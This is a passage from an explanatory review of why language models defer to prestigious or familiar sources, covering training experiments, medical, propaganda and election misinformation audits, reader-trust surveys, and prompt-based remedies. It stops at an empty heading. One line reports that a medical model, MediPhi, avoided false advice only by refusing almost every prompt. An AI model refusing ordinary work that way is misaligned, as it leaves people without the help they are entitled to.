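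Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether models can learn from records in this way. They gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about the aliases, mixed with statements of whom each alias stood for. Every statement included one of two random strings, which worked like the names of two sources. Statements with the reliable string always matched the answers, while those with the unreliable string never did. For example, if a statement with the reliable string identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen.

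In a second round of training, the model saw statements about new aliases, with no questions or answers to check them against. It later did better on questions about aliases whose statements had the reliable string, and the difference was small but statistically significant. Nothing in the second round rewarded the model for treating the strings differently, so the first round must have changed how it learned.

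The researchers then made the strings imperfect guides to accuracy. Statements with the reliable string were true 95% of the time, and statements with the unreliable string were false 95% of the time. The model absorbed false statements with the reliable string more than true statements with the unreliable one, even though answers in its training data contradicted the false statements. This looks like misplaced deference, although the test asked for the name behind each alias, which the statements gave directly and for which the answers gave only indirect evidence.

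One result doesn't fit, because on the same kind of question the model did better with a string it had never seen than with the reliable one. It may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to trust the reliable one. But when the researchers merged the two rounds of training, the model did better with the reliable string, and they have no firm explanation for either result.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, used sources that looked more like newspapers. They wrote conflicting biographies of invented people and credited them to two groups of invented newspapers. For some of these people, they added extra biographies with no source, most of which agreed with the first group. After training, the model also favoured the first group's claims about people with no extra biographies. The model had almost no preference when the extra biographies were evenly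 split, and its preference grew as the split became more uneven.

The same method could undo a preference the model already had. LLaMA-2-7B favoured claims written in the style of a newspaper over conflicting claims in the style of a novel 64% of the time. Adding biographies that supported both styles equally removed this preference, and adding biographies that agreed with the novels nine times as often as with the newspapers reversed it. Li, Cao and colleagues suggest that the original preference arose because newspapers agree with other text more often than novels do. They didn't test this by training a model from scratch.

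In these experiments, the model learns which source agrees with the rest of its training text, which isn't always the correct one. If most pages repeat the same mistake, a source that repeats it will seem more reliable than one that corrects it. A widely copied outlet would also seem more reliable, because the copies agree with it. This could help explain why models' ratings of websites follow the sites' prominence so closely in Yao and colleagues' tests.

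### Text that comes with its web address

A model can learn a source's track record only if it can tell which text came from that source. Newspaper articles often name the outlets they quote, but developers usually train models on web pages without their URLs.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed how much a label can affect what a model learns. They trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. One eighth of the text was useful biographies, about people whose details appeared 100 times each, and the rest was junk about people who hardly appeared at all. Models trained on this mix stored only about one twentieth as much information from the useful biographies as models trained on those biographies alone. When the researchers put the same special marker at the start of every useful biography, without telling the models what it meant, that fraction rose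 to one half.

Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to a web domain such as wikipedia.org and conclude that models can learn on their own which domains are rich in knowledge. But the junk biographies were too rare to be worth memorising, not false, so the experiment shows that a label can affect what a model stores and gives little evidence about what it will believe.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) later used real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put each page's domain above its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the average benchmark score of an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. Replacing the domains with meaningless codes also worked, which suggests that the main benefit came from marking which pages belonged together.

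The addresses also affected the finished model. It answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Across ten tests, adding a suitable address raised this model's average score by 0.5 points and an ordinary model's by only 0.1. The ordinary model had still learned something about websites, since its writing became less toxic after a Wikipedia address.

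These results show that a model can associate a web address with a certain quality of answer, but not that it believes one site over another. A model given 4chan's address may only be imitating what people write there.

Labels don't always help. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only specific labels made training faster, while broad ones made no noticeable difference. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial languages, models trained with labels were worse at identifying the kind of text from a short prompt because they had learned to rely on the label.

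There is therefore good evidence that models can learn about sources from training text, but only indirect evidence that today's models got their preferences that way. Perhaps the best indirect evidence is that models from different companies tend to rank sources similarly. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* tentatively attributes this to the web text they share, though similar methods of later training could also contribute.

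### What preference training can add

In preference training, developers give a model pairs of replies to the same prompt, with one reply in each pair marked as better. The training makes the better reply more likely and the worse one less likely.

Song and colleagues used this method to create a source preference. They took pairs of real product listings in which one product met exactly one more of the shopper's requirements than the other, and replaced the real shops' names with invented ones, such as Kelto and Varnis. The reply marked as better always chose the better product, whichever shop it came from. Kelto had the better product in 50% of the 5,000 pairs in one version of the training data, 80% in another and 20% in the third.

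The researchers trained three models with eight or nine billion parameters, then tested them on new pairs in which both products met the same requirements. Each product appeared under both shop names and in both positions, so a model with no source preference would choose each shop half the time. They repeated the experiment with two other pairs of invented shops, and then with Amazon against eBay, Etsy and AliExpress.

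| Training | Invented shop chosen | Amazon chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 50% | 53.7–62.7% |
| Shop had the better product in 50% of pairs | about 50% | 49.7–51.9% |
| Shop had the better product in 80% of pairs | 70.1–75.1% | 78.0–82.5% |
| Shop had the better product in 20% of pairs | 24.5–28.5% | 17.7–25.3% |

The models learned to prefer a shop although nobody had rewarded them for choosing it. A company whose raters judged every product on its merits could therefore still end up with a model that favours Amazon, if Amazon's products were better more often in the training data. Balanced pairs almost eliminated the models' initial preference for Amazon.

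In the 80% version, the learned preference was a reasonable way to choose between two listings that looked equally good, because the shop's name did predict which product was better. The experiment shows that training can turn a name into a tiebreaker. It doesn't show whether training can make a name outweigh better content, because the test included no pairs in which the favoured shop had the worse product.

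It also doesn't show where existing preferences came from. In real searches, the sources that models preferred also tended to have items that met more requirements. Among the 20 most common sources for each model, the correlation between the two was 0.78 for products, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for academic papers. We would expect this if models had learned from similar patterns in training, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show what was in the training data.

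*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* includes tests of two models built from the same base, Llama-3.1-8B. Meta trained one to follow instructions, and DeepSeek trained the other on reasoning written by its own model, R1. Their source preferences differ markedly, so later training must have changed the preferences of at least one of them. The comparison doesn't show which part of the training did this. DeepSeek's version may have picked up R1's preferences along with its reasoning.

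### Do human raters reward citations?

Developers often use people's choices to decide which reply is better, so a model could also learn from what impresses those people. *Search Arena* (2025) found that users comparing answers from AI models that could search the web tended to prefer those with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't support the claims.

Some of this preference may be for better answers. Models that drew on more search material also cited more sources, and their answers may have been more thorough. That wouldn't explain why irrelevant citations helped. Their effect looks more like a response to a surface cue.

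A model trained on such choices would probably learn to write more citations. *Search Arena* doesn't test whether it would also become more willing to accept claims that come with citations. Khurana and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that it would, since fabricated citations seemed to make several models reject more claims, including true ones. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same human choices, but balance the number of citations between preferred and rejected answers for one of them. If the copy trained without this balancing deferred more to cited claims in its input, the raters' preference for citations would be a cause of that deference. Until someone reports such a result, this explanation is weaker than those based on training text and preference training.

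### Stronger preferences in larger and newer models

Source preferences tend to be stronger in larger models. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* found this for news outlets, journals and shops. Li, Cao and colleagues found that the preference for newspaper style over social media style grew with size among the Pythia models, which all learned from the same text. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the effect of the reliable string first became noticeable at one billion parameters. But the larger models had also learned more about the famous people behind the aliases, which may have made the effect easier to detect.

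The trend is especially steep in Liao and Cao's tests with pictures of news pages. In the InternVL family, the two-billion-parameter model's odds of calling the page credible were about 9 times as high for its most trusted outlet as for its least trusted one. The ratio was about 100 at eight billion parameters and 400,000 at fourteen billion. Size isn't the only influence, since two models from different families, each with about seven billion parameters, had ratios of roughly 10 and 54,000. Liao and Cao attribute that gap to training data, but the models differ in other ways too.

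Larger models' rankings of the outlets were also closer to human ratings, so part of the trend is better knowledge. But knowing that Reuters is more reliable than the *National Enquirer* doesn't justify unlimited confidence. A ratio of 400,000 might be defensible as a judgement of the outlets, but it would be far too high for judging whether one particular story is true, because even a poor newspaper gets many stories right.

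Song and colleagues' results let us check more directly whether stronger preferences lead to more mistakes. They found that newer Qwen and Llama models had stronger source preferences than older ones. The table compares the strength of each model's preferences with how often it chose the worse of two items, using averages calculated from their detailed results for products, hotels and papers. Strength is the average size, in percentage points, of a model's preference for or against each of 12 common sources.

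| Model | Strength of preference | Worse item chosen, both sources neutral | Worse item chosen, from a preferred source over a dispreferred one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.3 | 20% | 72% |
| Qwen3-30B | 13.4 | 16% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19.3 | 16% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7 | 32% | 65% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 13.2 | 21% | 79% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 15.3 | 20% | 68% |

The newer models made fewer mistakes than the oldest one in their family when neither source was preferred, but they didn't consistently improve when a preferred source had the worse item. Getting better at judging content evidently didn't keep them from favoring familiar names, which suggests that the stronger preferences are at least partly misplaced. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some percentages rest on only a few hundred comparisons and preferred sources may have advantages that the listed requirements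 don't capture. The newest Qwen model has the fewest parameters of the three, so size can't explain why its preferences are the strongest.

Other kinds of deference, however, have declined. In *PARROT*, GPT-4 usually gave up a correct answer when a self-described expert endorsed a wrong one, while GPT-5 almost never did. Newer models may be learning to discount authority that anyone can claim while relying more on names they recognise. That would be an improvement when the name is genuine and its reputation is relevant to the claim.

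## What does this do to misinformation and to readers' trust?

A chatbot that relies on established sources will repeat some of their mistakes but also reject many falsehoods from less reputable sources. Tests of language models and commercial chatbots have found both. How much this changes what people believe is less clear, because much of the evidence about readers comes from surveys that ask what they trust and click on.

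### False advice in hospital notes

Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested how often language models accept false medical advice, in a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* (2026). They gave 20 models 3.4 million prompts, according to a commentary on the study, The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation*. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a statement from the New York hospital system where the study's leaders work, describes three kinds of material:

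- real hospital discharge notes, each with one fabricated recommendation added
- common health myths from the discussion site Reddit
- 300 short clinical scenarios by physicians

With neutral prompts, the models accepted the false advice about 32% of the time. *Medical False Statements* (Dennstädt) reports that they accepted it 46.1% of the time in discharge notes and 8.9% of the time in Reddit posts. One altered note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance.

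Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concludes that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The Straits Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* attributes the gap to the source's apparent authority.

The 37-point gap is weaker evidence for either conclusion than it seems, because the notes and the posts contained different claims. Science-Based Medicine wrongly describes them as the same claims in two styles, which would have been a better experiment. Physicians made up new errors for the notes, while the posts repeated familiar rumours whose rebuttals were probably in the models' training text. The error in a note was also harder to spot, since it was a single line among genuine recommendations.

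The physicians' scenarios are a further reason for doubt, because the models accepted relatively few of the falsehoods in them. If clinical language alone made falsehoods convincing, the models should have accepted more. A fairer test would be to swap the claims, putting the cold-milk advice in a Reddit post and a Reddit myth in a discharge note, and see whether acceptance followed the claim or the document.

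Trusting a hospital's notes is usually sensible. If 99% of the recommendations in them are sound, a model that can't assess a recommendation for itself should accept it. But the neutral prompts asked the models to look for errors, and a reviewer who assumes a note is right because a hospital wrote it will miss its errors.

The study also can't show how well the models distinguish good advice from bad, because all the material contained something false. A model that rejected everything from Reddit would have scored perfectly on the Reddit posts. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none of the false advice, but only because it refused to answer almost every prompt.

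### A senior clinician's endorsement

Another part of the study tested authority more directly by keeping the claim the same and changing how the prompt introduced it. Science-Based Medicine reports that acceptance rose from 32% to 35% when the prompt included a senior clinician's endorsement. A physician's endorsement had a far larger effect in Mammen and colleagues' tests.

The three-point difference may understate the influence of authority. The neutral prompt asked the models to look for incorrect information, while the endorsed one asked whether they considered the statement correct, so the endorsement wasn't the only change. Most of the other rhetorical framings made the models less likely to accept false advice. Saying that many people supported the advice, for instance, lowered acceptance by almost 20 points on average. The models therefore accepted false advice over 20 points more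 often with a clinician's support than with popular support.

A careful reader would also give more weight to a clinician than to a crowd. The endorsement did not materially change how the models treated the Reddit myths, perhaps because they already had good reasons to reject them.

GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements, while Gemma-3-4B accepted more than 60%. Larger models generally did better, but models with extra medical training did worse than general ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. According to The Lancet, the study didn't look at patients' health or how far users trusted the models.

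### A disease that doesn't exist

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in blog posts and two preprints (research papers that haven't been peer reviewed). According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, in April of that year Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini blamed it on too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it.

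The papers contain obvious signs that they are fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper includes a statement that all of it is made up. Anyone who read these passages would have dismissed the papers.

The project could not show that the scholarly form outweighed the content, because the disease also appeared in blog posts and nobody tested a version without the papers. The disease's name was invented, so there was also no established source to contradict the false ones. A chatbot that had only a title or a short extract would have missed the jokes.

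Some of the worst answers were to questions that mentioned bixonimania by name and so implied that the disease exists. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI*, Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described only the symptoms, chatbots suggested bixonimania only after ruling out conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions.

Some scientists cited the preprints too, and one of their papers appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this made the chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, though she didn't measure the effect. The citation was almost no evidence that the disease existed, because the scientists who wrote the paper had evidently not read the preprint. But a reader who knew only that a peer-reviewed journal had mentioned bixonimania would have had a fairly good reason to believe in it.

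### State propaganda

Chatbots did much better on foreign propaganda in a test described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR ran the test with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so the second question asked why Ukraine had bombed it.

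In July 2026, the researchers asked six chatbots with web access the 30 questions. The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the story at the start, analyse it accurately at some point and reach the right conclusion.

NPR also compared the chatbots with four search engines, using a looser standard. A search failed only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story uncritically, and a chatbot failed only if it didn't challenge the story at all. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the results themselves. Google's summaries still debunked most of the stories, while Bing's usually didn't.

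The chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines linked to them, so avoiding bad sources can't explain their success. In at least some cases, the chatbots considered who was making the claim. When the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition for the Taiwanese president's resignation, ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. A reader who didn't know where the numbers came from would have had no reason to doubt them.

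Anthropic's Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in answers that succeeded. The sources may have caused the failures, but there may also have been fewer reliable reports on those questions.

The choice of stories probably helped the chatbots, since NewsGuard had already fact-checked all of them and corrections may have been easy to find. But Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the supposed failures gave users useful context. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports a worse result from a NewsGuard audit in August 2025, when ten AI tools repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time. The two tests used different questions and tools, so comparing them doesn't show how much chatbots have improved.

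### Partisan sites that look like local news

NewsGuard also audited how chatbots use American partisan websites that pose as independent local newspapers. Two of its analysts reported the results in Politico in September 2026, and Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes their findings. The analysts asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that 12 such sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning, had covered. The chatbots cited at least one of these sites in 48.2% of 168 answers, ranging from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan.

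A month later, NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) examined a network of 37 sites set up on a single day in September. Ten posed as local news outlets, each promoting one Democrat in a competitive congressional race. The Kalamazoo Beacon described itself as covering southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories were about the candidate Sean McCann. When NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in the district cared about affordability, it ranked McCann first for having the most detailed published plan and cited the Beacon.

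NPR asked ChatGPT and Gemini 37 questions about the ten races. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, including 17 that cited a site posing as a local news outlet. Gemini never cited the network.

These tests counted citations, and a chatbot can cite a partisan site without repeating anything false. The network's articles linked to sources including congressional voting records and mainstream news reports, so many of their claims may be true. The more likely harm is a one-sided answer. An answer based on 16 stories about McCann could be accurate in every sentence and still leave out his opponent's plans for lowering prices.

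The 48.2% is also higher than it would be for election questions in general, because NewsGuard deliberately asked about subjects that the partisan sites had covered. A broader study by Forum AI, described in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), still judged that 90% of four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That figure combines very different faults, so the finding that nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error is easier to interpret.

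Gemini may have done well in NPR's test without recognising the sites as unreliable. Google's ordinary search didn't list them on its first page, so Gemini may never have received them. It also declined to answer seven of the questions. In the September audit, which used different sites, Gemini cited a partisan site in 41.7% of its answers.

### Why a preference for established sources can fail

Schuster and colleagues borrow a distinction between reputed credibility, which rests on what others say about a source, and presumed credibility, which rests on what kind of source it is. This distinction may explain why chatbots handled propaganda better than fake local news. People have written a great deal about Chinese state media, so a model can learn their reputation. The Kalamazoo Beacon was less than six weeks old when NPR tested it, and no one had written about its reliability. A model could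 judge it only by what kind of source it appeared to be, and most models favour newspapers. Neither audit tested this explanation by changing how the sites looked.

Trusting anything that looks like a local newspaper is a good policy as long as impostors are rare. Suppose that on questions with two possible answers, genuine local papers are right 95% of the time and impostors are right half the time.

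| Share of impostors among pages on the question | Chance that a page is right | Odds that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.6% | 17 to 1 |
| 10% | 90.5% | 9.5 to 1 |
| 50% | 72.5% | 2.6 to 1 |
| 100% | 50% | 1 to 1 |

The network's share of pages about the question being asked is the share that matters, and it may be close to 100% for an obscure election even if the network is a tiny part of the whole web. When NPR asked ChatGPT about five city council candidates in Michigan, ChatGPT cited a site from the network every time. Researchers call a subject with so little credible coverage a data void.

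Falsely using a real outlet's name can do more damage, because the outlet's reputation comes with it. In the propaganda test, NPR found that Meta AI attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never reported this. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated the magazine.

Meta AI wrongly attributed the claim to *Le Point*, so a more accurate view of the magazine's reliability wouldn't have helped. Someone who came across the video on a pro-Russian site might have wondered why it was there, but someone who read Meta AI's answer saw only the name of a well-known magazine. Meta AI did say that it couldn't find official confirmation, but not until the sixth paragraph.

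Similar names can cause the same confusion. In its 2025 audit, NewsGuard found chatbots mistaking Russian propaganda sites for century-old newspapers with nearly identical names.

Confirming who published a claim doesn't help when the institution is wrong. The discharge notes in the medical study were genuine except for the added line, and a real journal mentioned bixonimania. Governments can also influence what established sources publish. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom. If a model learns to trust sources that agree with most of its training text, state control of the press could make official claims look well supported.

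### Do readers check the sources?

Readers could catch some of these mistakes by opening the pages that a chatbot cites, but many say they wouldn't. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK for the Association of Online Publishers, a trade body. Only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in an answer, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI summary and 37% for AI Mode, Google's more conversational search.

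Other surveys give a somewhat better picture. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 9% of people in 27 countries and territories used chatbots for news, and 4% always or often clicked through to the original news source, which is roughly four in ten of those users. The institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that a third of people said they consistently clicked on the links in AI search answers, while 28% said they rarely or never did.

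People may misremember their habits or exaggerate how careful they are. They may also open one link without checking the claim that matters.

A second article about the publishers' survey, Reeves's *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (2026), says that trust in an AI answer depends on the source it cites.

| Opinion of the cited source | Trust in the AI answer |
|---|---|
| Completely trusted | more than 90% |
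| Neither trusted nor distrusted | about 25% |
| Completely distrusted | about 10% |

Reeves concludes that readers' opinion of the source determines whether they trust the answer, but the survey shows only that trust in the source and trust in the answer are correlated. Generally trusting people may trust both, and people who have just rated a source highly may feel they should do the same for the answer. The trade body also has an interest in showing that chatbots need its members' reputations. A stronger test would give people the same answer under different outlets' names, as Hovland and Weiss did with their articles.

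If the pattern is causal, the fake local papers may have gained less than their operators hoped, since few readers would have had an opinion of a newspaper called the Kalamazoo Beacon. The false *Le Point* story would be more dangerous, at least for people who trust the magazine.

Trusting the source can also be a reason not to check. In the same survey, 32% of people who completely trusted a source said they would stop at the AI answer. So did 35% of those who completely distrusted it, presumably because they saw no point in reading more.

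The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. This doesn't show that using a chatbot makes people trust it, since people who already trust chatbots are more likely to use them. Some of this trust may come from a misunderstanding, because 37% of respondents to the publishers' survey didn't realise that AI tools sometimes make up information or sources.

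### Answers that sound or look reliable

A reader who sees links throughout an AI answer may assume that they support all of its claims, even when they don't. NPR reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated. An unsupported claim can still be true, so the one-in-nine figure isn't an error rate.

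The people in *Search Arena* who preferred answers with more citations may not have believed those answers more firmly. To measure belief, researchers could show people the same false answer with no citation, with a link to a page that doesn't support it, or with a link to a respected outlet's page that doesn't support it, and then ask how likely the answer is to be true.

An experiment provides direct evidence that an answer's style affects whether people believe it. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational, according to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.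 A conversational manner adds no support to a medical claim, so it is a surface cue that affects what people believe.

The researchers also varied whether people could check the answer. Some saw only a small warning icon, some could click a button to check the evidence, some had to click it before continuing, and the rest had no such option. Nearly half of participants checked when they had the option. Trust fell only among people who clicked. Those who chose to click may already have been more doubtful, a problem that the compulsory button avoids. Every participant received false information, so the experiment can't show whether checking would help people keep their trust in a true answer.

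### Labels that influence people and models

Some labels affect people and language models in similar ways. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave people and language models the same information, labeled sometimes as written by a human and sometimes as written by an AI. Both trusted it more under the human label. Eye-tracking showed that people relied heavily on the labels.

Models can be more sensitive to such labels than people. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) had people and 13 AI models choose between literary passages by humans and by AI. Without labels, the models chose the AI's passage 49.4% of the time. They chose it 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% of the time when the researchers falsely labelled it as human writing. The difference between the correct and false labels was 34.3 percentage points for the models and 13.7 for people.

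*Label Over Logic?* found that labels had little effect on models' judgements of logic but a large effect on people. Its 505 American participants rated the logical accuracy of comments from 1 to 5 and later rated their trust in the commenter. The table shows their average accuracy ratings for comments that contained a fallacy, followed by their trust in the commenter.

| Label | Accuracy of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
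|---|---|---|
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |

The AI label made little difference compared with no label, so most of the effect came from the human labels making people more lenient. Participants who saw the two human labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they read less critically. They were about as confident in their ratings as people who saw the AI labels.

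Labels probably affected models more in the other two studies because the text alone doesn't settle whether to trust health information or which of two passages is better written.

According to the Reuters Institute, a third of the people who use chatbots for news ask them how reliable a source is. A chatbot can help if it has information about the source that the user lacks, as ChatGPT did with the Taiwanese petition. If both rely on the source's newspaper-like name, the chatbot's assessment adds little. To find out what the Kalamazoo Beacon really was, one of them would have to look through its stories and notice that they were all about the same candidate.

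## What reduces misplaced deference, and at what cost?

A good remedy makes a model reject an authority's false claims while still accepting its true corrections. It is easy to achieve only the first. Suppose a model gets 75% of two-option questions right on its own and consults a source that is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the model always follows the source, it adopts all the source's errors but is right 90% of the time. If a developer trains it to ignore sources, it will give the wrong answer to only 25% of the questions the source gets wrong. That would look like a great success in a flip-rate test, but the model's accuracy would have dropped from 90% to 75%.

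Kumar and Chopra therefore recommend testing both. Researchers could change the source of a claim in a tool's response without changing the claim, and separately change whether the claim is true. Most studies of remedies have measured only how much the remedies weaken a source's influence.

### Telling a model to ignore prestige

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt, but this often does little. When *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* told models not to favour any news source, some chose left-leaning and centrist outlets even more often.

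Jinadu and colleagues tried two more detailed instructions on models recommending academic papers. The mild one was to judge only the technical contribution and disregard fame, institutions, h-indices and citation counts. The strong one was to ignore every sign of prestige and rely solely on the abstract. The table shows how often recommendations changed when the researchers swapped the papers' credentials, and how often the models mentioned credentials in their explanations.

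| Instruction | Recommendations changed | Explanations mentioning credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Mild | 41.9% | 13.4% |
| Strong | 31.4% | 7.6% |

The strong instruction eliminated about three-quarters of the mentions of credentials but less than a third of the changes in recommendations. Jinadu and colleagues warn that anyone who checks only a model's explanations will underestimate how much credentials affect it. The warning is sound, but the gap between the two reductions may be smaller than it looks, because some recommendations would have changed by chance, which an instruction about prestige can't prevent. If chance accounted for 20 percentage points of the change rate in each condition, the strong instruction would have cut the remainder from about 24 points to 11, or by roughly half.

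The mild instruction seemed to backfire in the three frontier models. The rate of changed recommendations rose from 21.2% to 26.0% in GPT-5.4, from 27.6% to 32.0% in Gemini 3 Flash and from 26.4% to 28.8% in Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of these increases is statistically significant alone, but the three together are. They don't necessarily mean more deference to prestige, because a model that overcorrected and began avoiding famous authors would also change its recommendations after a swap. The strong instruction reduced changes in all eight models, so a developer who uses an instruction should probably choose the strong wording and test it.

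Spelling out how a model should use source labels can also have unexpected effects. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested models that read evidence and decide whether it supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Each source had a label such as "high" or "low" trust. They swapped the high and low labels without changing the evidence or the sources' names. In their view, the labels should affect a model's confidence and whether it asks for more evidence, but the verdict should depend only on the content of the evidence.

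With this rule in the prompt, verdicts became more sensitive to the labels in 14 of 15 model-dataset combinations. In one four-billion-parameter model, the share of confident verdicts that changed rose from 8.9% to 20.0%. Almost all of the changes were to or from "insufficient". The prompt had also advised models to ask for more evidence when they had only low-trust sources, so the model was mostly following that advice.

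Withholding a verdict when every source loses its good rating is also reasonable, as Su and colleagues partly concede. Switching from "supports" to "refutes" when the evidence hasn't changed is much harder to justify. These reversals made up about 2.0% of confident verdicts without the rule and 1.4% with it, so the rule may have slightly reduced the more serious mistake.

### Giving the model something else to go on

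Instructions seem to work better when they tell a model what to look for. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* asked GPT-4.1 Nano to choose between Amazon sellers. The model picked the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to prioritise price. When told to prioritise delivery, it picked the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%, but gave less weight to price.

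Adding prices to listings that lacked them weakened models' preference for certain shops. Song and colleagues compared this remedy with two instructions. In one, they told the model that a shop's web address had nothing to do with its prices, and in the other, that the less preferred shop was usually cheap. The table shows how often each model chose the preferred shop.

| Model | No remedy | Price added | Told address is irrelevant to price | Told disliked shop is cheap |
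|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Adding the price is the soundest of these remedies because it replaces a guess with a fact, but someone has to find the price. Praising the shop a model was biased against had a larger effect on three of the models, but it only counters one preconception with another. The models changed their choices because of an unsupported statement in the prompt, so they were still showing deference. A developer would also need to know in advance which shop each model was biased against.

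Zhang and colleagues worked on the opposite problem, giving too little weight to a source's track record. They reran their scenarios about conflicting observers on three Qwen models, adding material after the original input. The table shows how many percentage points the models' choices moved when the researchers swapped the observers' records.

| Added material | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
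|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Relevant facts restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts organised by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Organised facts and a rule for weighing evidence | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Rereading the records alone led both 27-billion-parameter models to use them more. Organising the facts added little, but the rule added another 39.2 points in one model and 47.2 in the other. Both models still used the records less than GPT-6 Sol did without help.

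The smallest model hardly responded to the records, whatever the researchers added to the prompt. The rule did make it more sensitive to whether two reports came from separate observations, raising that effect from 36.2 to 58.2 points. A prompt that helps one model can also make another worse. In Qwen3.5-27B, even irrelevant text reduced the influence of the order of the reports, from 41.8 to 16.0 points, but in the smallest model all four additions increased it.

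All three models still answered every question correctly when a trusted record settled it, so the additions did not reduce accuracy on easy cases. The unresolved cases had no correct answer, so the experiment showed a change in how models use evidence but could not show a gain in accuracy.

The method also depends on someone supplying accurate track records, and few websites have such a record. If anyone could write "7 of our last 8 reports were correct" on a page, a model that gave more weight to track records would be easier to mislead.

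Asking a model to judge reliability for itself may not help much. In a preliminary experiment, *ConflictScore* (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B assess the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before it rewrote its answers to questions about common misconceptions. The model's score rose from 85.03 to 85.19. This may be because, as Zhang and colleagues' results suggest, a model can identify the better source and still not use that judgement.

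### Hiding the source

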